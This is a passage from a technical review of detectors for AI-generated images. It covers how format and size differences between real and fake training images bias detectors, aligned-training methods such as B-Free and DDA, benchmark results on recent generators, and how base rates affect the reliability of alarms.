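Augmentation treats real and fake images alike, so it cannot fully remove an existing difference between them. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt and colleagues examined six commonly used datasets. In all six, the generated images were PNGs, which preserve every pixel value, while the photographs were mostly JPEGs or had been converted from JPEGs. The generated images also came in a few fixed sizes, but the photographs in most of the datasets varied in size.

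The experiments used GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs, mostly JPEGs saved at quality 96, with PNG images from eight generators. The group trained a ResNet50 classifier on one generator at a time. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, average accuracy across generators was 53.9%, close to chance, because the classifiers classified the compressed fakes as photographs.

Compression can also destroy a generator's marks, so this result has two possible explanations. The group therefore took uncompressed portrait photographs, which contain no such marks, and compressed them. The table shows how often the classifier trained on Midjourney images correctly labeled them as real.

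| Portraits saved as | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The classifier evidently treated compression as a sign that a picture was real.

Image size was a second clue. ResNet50 resizes every picture to 224 pixels, which halves a typical ImageNet photograph of about 450 pixels but shrinks a 256-pixel generated image only slightly. A classifier can tell the two apart by how much they were shrunk. In a test on photographs of many sizes, the classifier trained on 128-pixel BigGAN images did well except on very small photographs, while the one trained on 1,024-pixel Midjourney images did worse on large ones.

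Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences. They kept only photographs of quality 96 and saved the generated images at the same quality. They also limited training to generators that produce 512-pixel images and to photographs with a width and height between 450 and 550 pixels, with equal numbers of real and generated images for every subject. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for the transformer network Swin-T.

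Although some results improved, classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on the generator Wukong, which, like Stable Diffusion, produces 512-pixel images. Their earlier success on Wukong had depended partly on image size. When training and test images share a bias, a detector can look better at recognising new generators than it is.

The overall gain is harder to explain, because every part of GenImage has the same compression difference, so a detector relying on it should have worked on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs reproduce compression marks. A biased classifier might then learn to distinguish real compression marks from one model's version of them, and what it learned would not carry over to another model. They did not test this explanation.

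### Bias and lack of robustness

A drop in accuracy after compression does not show whether a detector is biased. Duan trained a detector on photographs and versions of them rebuilt by Stable Diffusion's decoder. It caught 99.3% of the test fakes before JPEG compression and 3.2% afterwards. The compression may have destroyed the traces left by the decoder, or the detector may have learned that compressed pictures are real.

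Duan deliberately created the bias in a second detector by training it on compressed photographs and uncompressed reconstructions. The detector correctly classified 83.1% of compressed photographs but 26.6% of uncompressed ones. It caught all the uncompressed fakes and 21% of the compressed ones, so it was mostly detecting compression.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose a way to measure bias from a detector's scores. If C(x) is the score of image x, from 0 for real to 1 for fake, and T is a processing step such as JPEG compression, the score shift is

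Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

A positive shift means that processing makes the image look more fake to the detector. The method averages the shift separately over real and fake images, which gives Δ_R and Δ_F.

If compression raises the average score of photographs from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of fakes from 0.9 to 0.6, the shifts of +0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero. Both averages move closer to 0.5 without an overall shift towards either class, so the detector lacks robustness but is not biased. If photographs instead start at an average of 0.4 and both averages fall by 0.3, the sum is −0.6, and the detector is biased towards classifying compressed images as real.

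To obtain one number, the method adds the two shifts at each strength of processing l, ignores the sign and averages over all strengths L:

ATS = (1/|L|) · Σₗ |Δ_R(l) + Δ_F(l)|

The result, called aggregated transformation sensitivity, lies between 0 and 2.

A value far from zero does not always come from unbalanced training data. Some detectors look for a generator's marks and give a low score when they find none. If compression removes those marks, the fakes' scores may fall from 0.95 to 0.05 while the photographs' scores stay at 0.05. The sum of the two changes is then −0.9, even if the training images all had the same processing. The measure reliably shows the direction of a detector's errors, but finding their cause requires a controlled experiment.

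### Three detectors trained on the same pictures

Ricker and colleagues ran such an experiment with 800 uncompressed photographs and 800 images generated by FLUX with matching subjects. They trained three detectors, each a single linear layer on CLIP features, and varied only the JPEG compression of the training images. The table shows the average shifts on 200 other images per class, across a range of JPEG qualities.

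| Training images | Shift for photographs | Shift for fakes | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only photographs compressed, at quality 80 | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only fakes compressed, at quality 80 | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

When real and fake training images were processed the same way, detector scores hardly changed except under very strong compression. Processing them differently produced two detectors that reacted to compression in opposite directions, even though both used the same network and the same pictures.

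A conventional robustness test compresses real and fake images equally and records the change in accuracy. It would give similar results for the two biased detectors, because each gets one class wrong. Their opposite errors appear only when testers examine the scores or when the two classes are compressed differently, as they often are online.

### Six published detectors

The same study tested six published detectors on 1,000 uncompressed photographs and on images of matching subjects from several generators. RINE uses features from several layers of CLIP, DRCT trains on photographs rebuilt by diffusion models, and AIDE combines CLIP features with selected high- and low-frequency patches. The table gives the results for JPEG qualities from 100 down to 10.

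| Detector | Shift for photographs | Shift for fakes | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

For five of the six detectors, compression moved the two classes in opposite directions, which mostly indicates that evidence was lost. AIDE reacted almost exactly like the detector trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. Ricker and colleagues attribute this to AIDE's use of high frequencies, which JPEG weakens. The training data may also contribute, because AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and Grommelt and colleagues had found a format difference in that combination.

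AIDE's accuracy on this test set rose with compression. It gave the uncompressed photographs an average score of 0.64 and the fakes 0.80, so it labeled many photographs as fake. Saving the pictures at quality 100 lowered the averages to 0.14 for photographs and 0.50 for fakes. AIDE then labeled most photographs correctly, but only because of the file format.

None of the six detectors was free of bias across all the processing steps:

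- WebP compression affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, and raised DRCT's scores.
- Enlarging a picture raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, while shrinking it lowered those of UnivFD and SPAI.
- Rotation affected all six, and photographs slightly more than fakes.
- Conversion to greyscale lowered SPAI's average score for fakes from 0.87 to almost zero.

B-Free did worse on a second pair of datasets, particularly with compressed fakes, so even its low value depends on the test images. The method also cannot measure bias towards particular subjects, because no simple operation changes what a picture shows and leaves everything else the same.

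### A photograph and its reconstruction

Differences in subject matter can also mislead detectors. In slides for their B-Free detector, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues show that detectors' scores for DALL·E 3 images depend on which photograph collection the images were modelled on, even though the same generator made them all.

Aligned training avoids misleading differences between real and fake images by making each fake from a real photograph, so that the two share their subject, size and most of their processing history. Self-blended faces use the same kind of pairing to train a network to recognize the seams left by blending. A detector for fully synthetic images needs training copies that carry a generator's marks instead of a seam.

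*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) begins with a flaw in an earlier detector by Corvi and colleagues. The detector's generated training images were all 256 pixels wide, while many of its photographs were larger. Training cut a random piece from each picture and resized it to 256 pixels. Resizing could therefore enlarge or shrink pieces of photographs, but could only enlarge pieces of generated images.

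The detector learned this difference. Its scores for Stable Diffusion images dropped sharply when the images were shrunk, and its scores for photographs rose when the photographs were enlarged. The scores of detectors trained on aligned pairs changed much less in both tests.

The method of Sundara Rajan and colleagues has three steps:

1. Pass a photograph x once through the encoder E and decoder D of a latent diffusion model, without any diffusion steps. The result is D(E(x)).
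2. Label the photograph real and its reconstruction fake.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the pairs.

Marks that a detector learns from reconstructions should also occur in fully generated images, because the decoder produces both. A stricter version of aligned training puts each photograph and its reconstruction in the same training batch, with the same crop and random changes.

The clearest gain was on the generator Playground. Its diffusion network is much larger than that of the generator used to make the training images, but the two have closely related decoders. The table gives the share of images classified correctly, before and after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes.

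| Training | Photographs, processed | Playground, unprocessed | Playground, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated images (Corvi and colleagues) | 98.4% | 82.1% | 24.3% |
| Reconstructions | 99.9% | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| Reconstructions in matched batches | 99.5% | 99.5% | 76.4% |

Training on aligned pairs also required fewer images. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes, a detector trained on reconstructions caught 83.4% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 46.5% for one trained on ordinary generated images.

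In another experiment, the group replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs, and rebuilt those pictures with a Stable Diffusion decoder. The resulting detector was trained on no photographs or fully generated images. It caught more than 98% of the unprocessed images from each of six sources, but correctly classified only 85.0% of photographs. The marks a decoder leaves therefore depend little on the subject of the picture, but a detector still needs some training on real photographs to avoid false alarms.

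Some of the training photographs had been saved as WebP, but their reconstructions lacked WebP's compression marks. The detectors therefore learned to associate WebP with real pictures, and their scores for Stable Diffusion images fell steeply as WebP compression increased. The detector trained on computer-drawn pictures was much less affected because none of its "real" images had unknown compression.

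### Regenerating the whole picture

B-Free keeps the pairing but includes the diffusion steps. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2025) use an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an empty mask, so the model regenerates the complete photograph with the same content.

Guillaro and colleagues compared the average spectra of the changes over 2,000 images and found that regeneration left marks at lower frequencies than a plain pass through the autoencoder did. This should help detectors with compressed or shrunken pictures from the internet.

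Their program also replaces objects in some photographs with others of the same or a different kind, then either keeps the model's whole output or restores the original background. These edited images discourage the detector from relying on subject matter and teach it to recognise local edits. The training set has 309,102 generated images. Training uses crops of 504 × 504 pixels without resizing, so the marks keep their original frequencies.

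Guillaro and colleagues report that B-Free's balanced accuracy stayed above 80% under all the compression, resizing and blur they tested. Ricker and colleagues found that it had low JPEG sensitivity, which independently supports the approach. Its main drawback is the computation needed to generate the training images, which takes about 259 hours according to an estimate in the paper on the next method.

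### Copying fine detail from the photograph

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that plain reconstructions still differ from the original photographs. A decoded image can have more fine detail than a JPEG photograph, and most training photographs are JPEGs, so a detector can learn that rich fine detail means an image is fake. This is true of the training pairs but not of uncompressed photographs.

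Dual Data Alignment, or DDA, corrects this in three steps:

1. Rebuild the photograph with a VAE, as in the method of Sundara Rajan and colleagues.
2. Compute the DCT of both pictures. Wherever the horizontal or vertical frequency exceeds a threshold, replace the reconstruction's coefficient with the photograph's.
3. Mix the result x_syn with the photograph x_real, pixel by pixel:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn

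The program draws the photograph's weight, r, at random between 0 and a chosen maximum. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 110 in the reconstruction, an r of 0.4 gives 106. Mixing makes the decoder's marks fainter, so the detector has to learn to recognise fainter marks.

The best threshold was half the frequency range. At that setting, only the quarter of coefficients in the lower half of both directions comes from the reconstruction, so the network has to detect the decoder's marks below 0.25 cycles per pixel in each direction. This agrees with the earlier experiment on hybrid images, in which a detector gained almost nothing from frequencies above 0.25.

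### The masking test

To show that detectors use the surplus of fine detail, Chen and colleagues gave VAE reconstructions of photographs to SAFE, a detector that examines diagonal wavelet detail. SAFE caught 93% of them. They then set to zero every DCT coefficient whose horizontal or vertical frequency was above a cutoff, which they lowered from 95% to 80% of the range. This removed between about 10% and 36% of the coefficients and hardly changed how the pictures looked, but SAFE's detection rate fell sharply.

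Chen and colleagues conclude that SAFE probably relied on the amount of fine detail rather than on real traces of generation. The masking test is not decisive, because masking also removes any genuine decoder marks in the same frequency band, such as the small rise at the end of the spectrum. SAFE uses only fine detail, so masking would remove its evidence in either case.

SAFE's dependence on high frequencies is clearer on a test set built from DDA images, in which the photograph's own high frequencies replace those of the reconstruction. SAFE caught only 0.5% of these images, UnivFD caught 3.6%, and the aligned detector of Sundara Rajan and colleagues caught 86.6%. The aligned detector had evidently also learned marks at lower frequencies, although its training did not require it to.

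To test separately whether copying fine detail improves detection, the group trained the same network with and without DDA's second and third steps. The table shows balanced accuracy on four benchmarks. For GenImage, they compressed the generated images at quality 96 to match the photographs.

| Benchmark | Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector | Plain reconstructions, Chen and colleagues' network | DDA, same network |
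|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-2M | 95.5% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| GenImage | 79.0% | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 77.4% | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| Chameleon | 71.0% | 62.8% | 74.3% |

The gains from DDA are large on GenImage and Synthbuster but small on DRCT-2M, whose fakes come from models related to Stable Diffusion. Chameleon, a set of web images, many of them heavily processed, remains difficult.

DDA takes little compute because it needs no diffusion steps. Preparing its 11,800 fake images took about 36 minutes. Other groups have since used related ideas. *DinoLizer* (2025) describes a video method that puts the high-frequency bands of the original frames into the reconstructed ones, and another method that uses JPEG compression to make photographs and reconstructions more alike.

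### Reproducing the results

Aligned pairs remove misleading clues, but they also make a detector depend on one decoder's marks. Sundara Rajan and colleagues reached only 25.9% with matched batches and 9.6% without them on 1,950 images from FLUX, whose autoencoder differs greatly from the one used in training.

Duan repeated their method in December 2025 and got even weaker results on pictures from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images. The published detector caught 18.4% of them, and three detectors that Duan trained on reconstructions from Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX each caught fewer than 2%. Resizing and compression may partly explain this, since Duan's spectra show that JPEG compression hides the marks left by Stable Diffusion's decoder.

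Training on varied fakes from the web led a detector to mistake real images for fakes. The detector, trained on Chameleon, caught 85.4% of the Civitai images, but correctly classified only 47.5% of ordinary real images and 24.9% of works by human artists.

Duan also reviewed seven papers on detecting generated images. For four of them, other people had obtained results that differed from the published ones, and discussion with the authors explained three of these differences. For the work of Sundara Rajan and colleagues, the difference came mainly from preparing the images differently, and the results moved much closer to the published ones once the preparation matched. A detector's published accuracy therefore applies to a particular processing pipeline as much as to a network.

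### Two kinds of reconstruction

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether adding a second type of reconstruction to the training data could help a detector recognize more kinds of generated images. Besides VAE reconstructions, they used copies made by shrinking photographs to a quarter of their width and height and enlarging them with SRGAN, a GAN trained to sharpen small pictures. Training on VAE copies worked better for detecting diffusion images, and SRGAN copies worked better for GAN images, but a simple mixture of the two did not combine these strengths.

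Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict during training. Each step of training moves the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, known as the negative gradient. If g_v and g_s are the gradients for VAE and SRGAN copies, λ is the share of VAE copies and η is the step size, one step on the mixture changes the error on VAE copies by about

−η · [λ · ‖g_v‖² + (1 − λ) · g_v · g_s]

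When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the last term is negative and cancels some or all of the progress. In 50 measurements, however, the cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.015 and was negative 14 times. The two tasks were therefore nearly independent on average, so learning one did little for the other. This could slow training, but the measurements are weak evidence of a strong conflict.

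The group's solution was to train two networks separately, freeze them, and train a small third network to combine their internal features. Across 18 generators, the VAE network alone reached a balanced accuracy of 91.0% and the SRGAN network 88.3%. Averaging their features gave 91.3%, while the trained combination gave 94.6%.

The choice of pretrained encoder mattered almost as much as the second type of reconstruction. The table compares DDA with the combined system, using the encoder DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

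| Detector | Encoder | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | DINOv2 | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Combined system | DINOv2 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DDA | DINOv3 | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Combined system | DINOv3 | 94.1% | 95.1% |

With DINOv2, DDA's training on VAE copies alone left a 17.5-point gap between the two kinds of generator. Changing the encoder reduced the gap to 3.3 points without any SRGAN images. The combined system was also trained on partly synthetic copies, so its remaining advantage may not come entirely from the second reconstruction method.

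That advantage was smaller on 11 other benchmarks, where the combined system with DINOv3 averaged 94.3% and DDA 93.1%. On the FLUX images in EvalGEN, the combined system scored 90.0% and DDA 97.8%.

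## Which detectors catch which generators

Aligned training makes a detector depend on the marks of one decoder. Other types of detector also depend on particular marks, either specified in advance or learned from training images, and they work on a new fake only if it contains those marks.

The table below compares five families of detector on five types of fake. The families overlap, since B-Free and DDA also adapt large pretrained encoders, but these two differ by training on paired images.

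Most of the figures for fully synthetic images come from the benchmark in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 detector versions on 33 generators. For each generator, the benchmark compared up to 1,000 images with photographs from each of five collections separately, then averaged the five AUROCs. FOX is the paper's own detector, built on DINOv3. The Face X-ray figure comes from *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) and is an average over five face-swap datasets that were not in the detector's training data.

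Figures are AUROCs unless the cell states otherwise. Cells without a figure are predictions from the way the detectors work.

| Type of fake | Seam | Spectral | Reconstruction | Foundation model | Aligned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composited face swap | Good if the tool pastes the face, because the join remains. Face X-ray 69.6%, BlenD 91.3% | Weak, because most pixels come from a camera. F3-Net 74.3% | Weak, because the background never went through a decoder | Good after training on face swaps. Effort 91.7% | Weak, because reconstructed photographs contain no seam |
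| GAN image | Weak, because there is no seam. Self-blending detector 69.1% on StyleGAN faces | Good if upsampling marks survive. SPAI 92.9% on GigaGAN | Uncertain, because a GAN has no VAE decoder to match. One method 93.4% on BigGAN | Good with suitable training. RINE 93.4%, FOX 99.8% on GigaGAN | Good, but weaker if all training copies come from a VAE. B-Free 96.4% on GigaGAN |
| Latent diffusion image | Weak, because there is no seam. GenD 23.9% on fully generated faces | Varies with the decoder. SPAI 94.0% on SDXL, 61.2% on Stable Diffusion 3 | Excellent with the exact decoder, poor with another. Pandey's score caught 100% or 7% of SDXL images | Varies with the training fakes. On Stable Diffusion 3, RINE 30.7%, FOX 96.1% | Good if the decoder resembles the one used in training. B-Free 92.7% on Stable Diffusion 3 |
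| Autoregressive or multimodal generator | Weak, because there is no seam | Weak on the newest models. SPAI 63.7% on GPT-Image-2 | Weak, because there is no public decoder to match | Varies widely. On GPT-Image-2, RINE 29.4%, FOX 90.7% | Moderate. B-Free 73.1% on GPT-Image-2 |
| Local edit | Possible if software restores the original pixels around the edit | Good if the model redraws the whole picture. Linear classifier 94.1% on the background | Good if the model redraws the whole picture, otherwise weak | Good on familiar edits. FOX 99.9% | Good if the model redraws the whole picture. DDA flagged 94% of photographs that had only been through a decoder |

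The developers of GPT-Image-2 and similar commercial systems have not published their full designs, so the multimodal row groups generators that work from both text and images, though their processing steps may differ.

### Why the background matters

*A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) gives an example of how an unaltered background hides a face swap. Its detector measures brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each leading digit occurs. Its AUROC was between 94% and 99% on fully generated video, but on face swaps it was 62.4% for Celeb-DF and 71.7% for FaceForensics++.

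The paper's explanation is that too few pixels carry the mark. When a 400 × 400 pixel face appears in a full-HD frame, about 92% of the pixels counted come from the camera. In a typical face crop, the face would fill about 59% of the image. The Celeb-DF test did not use face crops, so it may understate what the method can do.

*Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) compared 19 face-swap detectors on 1,000 videos from ten datasets and found that all of them depend on accurate face detection and tracking, which is a weakness of working from face crops. The strongest detectors used CLIP or combined convolution with attention.

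### Two detectors from the same family

RINE and FOX both use large pretrained encoders, but RINE's AUROC on GPT-Image-2 was 29.4% and FOX's was 90.7%. One difference is that RINE's encoder is CLIP. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared eight encoders by training the same small classifier on top of each, leaving the encoders' weights unchanged. Across five unfamiliar generators, DINOv3 averaged 98.8%, DINOv2 94.7%, CLIP 88.1% and I-JEPA (a larger model trained to predict hidden parts of a picture) 71.9%.

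They attribute DINOv3's lead to its training method, which teaches a network to describe different crops and altered copies of a picture in the same way. The encoders also learned from different image collections, which may explain part of the lead.

The fakes used for training also made a large difference. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained RINE, SPAI and B-Free on the same 360,000 fakes used for FOX, 98.4% of which came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Nano Banana Pro, a later Google generator, RINE's AUROC rose from 33.5% to 93.8% and SPAI's from 60.8% to 94.9%. On GPT-Image-2, RINE improved to 74.8% but SPAI slipped to 62.1%. A likely reason for the difference between the two generators is that Google's models share marks that OpenAI's model lacks.

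The next table adds four other recent generators. It shows the original versions of the published detectors, together with FOX.

| Generator | PatchCraft | SPAI | RINE | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v7 | 94.8% | 83.7% | 63.7% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.7% | 60.8% | 33.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 53.3% | 82.1% | 62.4% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 55.4% | 34.5% | 11.9% | 44.5% | 53.6% |

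B-Free was trained on images regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, yet it detects images from Nano Banana Pro and Seedream almost perfectly. At least some of the marks it learned must therefore occur well beyond the Stable Diffusion family. But four of these five detectors failed on images from FLUX.2 Klein, and PatchCraft scored barely above chance, which is consistent with FLUX.2 Klein's decoder leaving different marks. These images do contain detectable evidence, because DeFake, an older detector that uses vision-language features, reached 86.5% on them.

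These results cast some doubt on the idea behind SPAI, that the spectra of real photographs provide a stable reference for any generator. SPAI's AUROC was close to 100% on Midjourney v5 and the first Stable Diffusion versions, but below 65% on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro and below 50% on FLUX.2 Klein. Newer generators may match the spectra of photographs more closely. Differences in file format between the fakes and the photographs could also affect some of these scores, because the benchmark did not convert all images to one format.

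### Twenty-three detectors without retraining

Most people who use a published detector download it and run it as it is. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 pretrained versions of 16 detection methods without retraining them. They sampled their test sets from 12 datasets, which together contain 2.6 million images from 291 generators, and classified an image as fake if its score exceeded 0.5.

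The best detector was Community Forensics, trained on images from thousands of generators, and the worst was CNNSpot, the 2019 classifier trained on ProGAN images. The abstract gives their mean accuracies as 75.0% and 37.5%. A table in the same paper gives Community Forensics 78.0%, but that figure leaves out two of the detector's released versions.

No detector was best on every dataset. SAFE's accuracy ranged from 3.2% on one dataset to 99.8% on another. The study compared the detectors' rankings on each pair of datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52.

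Training data mattered as much as design. Of two versions of AIDE with the same architecture, the one trained on GenImage, which includes images from several diffusion models, scored 53.5% on a collection of recent fakes, while the one trained on ProGAN images scored 4.7%.

The detectors did worst on recent commercial generators. Average accuracy was 21% on FLUX Dev, 18% on Firefly v4 and 24% on Midjourney v7, compared with 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The abstract gives the range for the recent commercial generators as 18–30%.

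Values this far below 50% look worse than guessing. The paper describes its test sets as balanced, but on a balanced set a detector that calls every image real is right half the time. If c is the share of fakes it catches and f the share of photographs it wrongly flags, then

accuracy = (c + 1 − f) / 2

An accuracy of 18% would require f to exceed c by 64 percentage points. The average detector would have to flag at least 64% of photographs while catching hardly any fakes, the reverse of how these detectors usually fail. UnivFD scored 0.2% on a whole dataset, so it would have to misjudge nearly every image, real or fake.

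The figures therefore almost certainly count only fakes, although the paper never states this. The collection with the newest generators is also named "MNW_fake". If the figures do count only fakes, the detectors caught 18% of Firefly v4 images. This is a serious failure but not worse than guessing, because a detector that calls every image real would catch none.

The same interpretation makes the overall ranking less reliable. If some datasets contain no photographs, a detector can raise its accuracy on them by calling more images fake, and the mean does not show how many photographs it would wrongly flag. A high average may therefore partly reflect a low threshold for calling an image fake.

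The results table probably contains errors. For 14 detectors, accuracy on the AI-GenBench and Nano-banana datasets differs by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is very unlikely for separate measurements on unrelated images. The paper also classes UnivFD as a frequency-based method, although UnivFD uses CLIP features.

Four of the authors have addresses at scam.ai, the website of a company that markets its own detector. Weak results for free detectors could help the company's sales. That is a reason to look for independent support, though it does not make the findings wrong.

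Other studies support the general pattern. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five networks on human art and on pictures from older latent diffusion models. They then tested the networks on 10,000 pictures in ten art styles, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated from descriptions of human works. The networks mistook many of the new pictures for human art but rarely flagged human art as generated. The CLIP network did best. *REALIS* reports that the average AUROC of detectors used without further training fell from 72% to 54% after the images were processed.

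Giakoumoglou and colleagues had better results with Midjourney v7, where PatchCraft and B-Free both exceeded 92% AUROC. Both findings can be true because these scores are AUROCs and the average over 23 detectors includes many old ones. The 18–30% range describes a typical older detector at its default setting, not the best available method.

### GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, collected 726 real images and made 726 fakes with each of two generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They made the fakes in three ways: from a written prompt, from a description of a real image, and by editing a real image according to an instruction. The set contains natural pictures, structured pages such as receipts and tables, and mixtures of the two, such as news pages.

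They tested four detectors from 2026. The table gives percentage accuracy, with earlier results on GenImage for comparison.

| Detector | GenImage | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 91.6 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| GAPL | 96.7 | 75.1 | 81.1 |
| IAPL | 96.7 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
| PGC | 98.3 | 57.2 | 72.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker artefacts of the new generators, but their image processing could also explain it. They resized every image to 320 × 320 pixels, compressed it as a JPEG and blurred it slightly. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, resizing alone removes all frequencies above 0.16 cycles per original pixel, including three of the four spectral spots that an eightfold enlargement can leave. They did not test unprocessed versions of the same images, so the effect of the new generators cannot be separated from that of the processing.

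PGC flagged 80.6% of the real natural pictures as generated, perhaps partly because blur and compression during preparation made them look unusually smooth. It also missed 61.1% of the natural pictures from GPT Image 2, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

Structured pages were not always the hardest to detect. IAPL caught 43.9% of the pages made by GPT Image 2 and 74.1% of its natural pictures. On Nano Banana 2, it caught 94.9% of the pages and 97.1% of the natural pictures, but only 63.6% of the mixed images. Results depend on the combination of detector, generator and content, so an average over all three can hide a complete failure on one combination.

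Zhang and colleagues also trained their own detector on half of the image groups. One part analyzes texture, and the other analyzes edges, lines and text boundaries. On the remaining images, it was 87.9% to 96.1% accurate, depending on the generator and type of content. These results can't be compared fairly with those of the four published detectors, because the new detector was trained on images from the same two generators. They do show that some evidence survives shrinking, compression and blur. Removing the part for edges and lines lowered accuracy on GPT Image 2's structured pages from 87.9% to 82.7%, so those features carry some of that evidence.

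### Pictures full of text

Text-heavy images are difficult for detectors trained on photographs, because screenshots and tables have flat backgrounds, sharp edges and no sensor noise. *TextRich* contains 6,109 such images from GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones, divided among posters, charts, receipts, tables and app screenshots. The table shows how five detectors performed on these images without retraining.

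| Detector | Evidence it uses | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Neighbouring-pixel differences | 89.0% | 81.2% | 3.2% |
| FreqNet | High frequencies | 57.5% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| CNNSpot | Marks of ProGAN images | 55.1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| SPAI | Spectra of photographs | 54.6% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 50.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% |

NPR's success suggests that GPT-Image-2 leaves upsampling traces in its original files, even though it is much newer than the GANs whose images NPR was trained on. File format may also have helped, because all the fakes were PNGs and some of the real images were JPEGs. But NPR missed nearly all the generated tables, which were also PNGs, so it cannot be relying on file format alone. It may have missed the tables because they contain large uniform areas, where neighbouring pixels are equal in both real and generated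 images.

After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR's detection rate fell to almost zero in all six categories.

SPAI missed 86% of the fakes and flagged only 4% of the real images. This is surprising because SPAI compares images with the spectra of photographs, so it might be expected to flag real screenshots and tables, which look nothing like photographs. Its final classifier learned from known fakes, so unusual spectra alone may not raise its score enough for it to flag an image.

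Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model, was more consistent across categories. It was 74.3% accurate overall when asked whether each image was real or generated, and 90.2% accurate on receipts, but it caught only 6.9% of the generated tables. CNNSpot caught over 62% of those tables, although it failed in almost every other category.

*TextFake* (2026) removes file-format differences by saving all of its 20,000 text-heavy images as JPEGs at quality 99. Zhang and colleagues report that existing detectors still perform clearly worse on it, so file formats alone do not explain the difficulty with text.

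None of these detection benchmarks covers the newest image models, such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, which already appear in *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a comparison of image generators. A detector's results on their predecessors are a reasonable first guess, but that guess can be far off, since detection results differ widely between Google's, OpenAI's and Black Forest Labs' generators.

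### When a good score misleads

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. On a benchmark with equal numbers of real and fake images, 95% of the images it flags are fake. When fakes are rare, many alarms are false, as the earlier example of a 99% accurate detector showed.

Now suppose a website checks 10,000 uploads, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real images, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged images are fake, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of fakes among the images, c the share of fakes caught and f the share of real images flagged, then

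share of flagged images that are fake = c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p))

When fakes are rare, the share of flagged items that are fake depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. In this example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises that share from 16% to 66%, while catching every fake raises it only to 17%.

On the TextRich benchmark, 96% of the images that NPR flagged were fake. If only 1% of the images were fake and NPR's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 21%.

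A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 detected fakes but only 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 78% of the images both flag would be fake. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes because many react to the same compression or camera processing, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

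Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks. If a quarter of the images the detector scanned were fake, about 86% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore more reliable for a fact-checker examining suspicious posts than for a website scanning every upload with the same detector.

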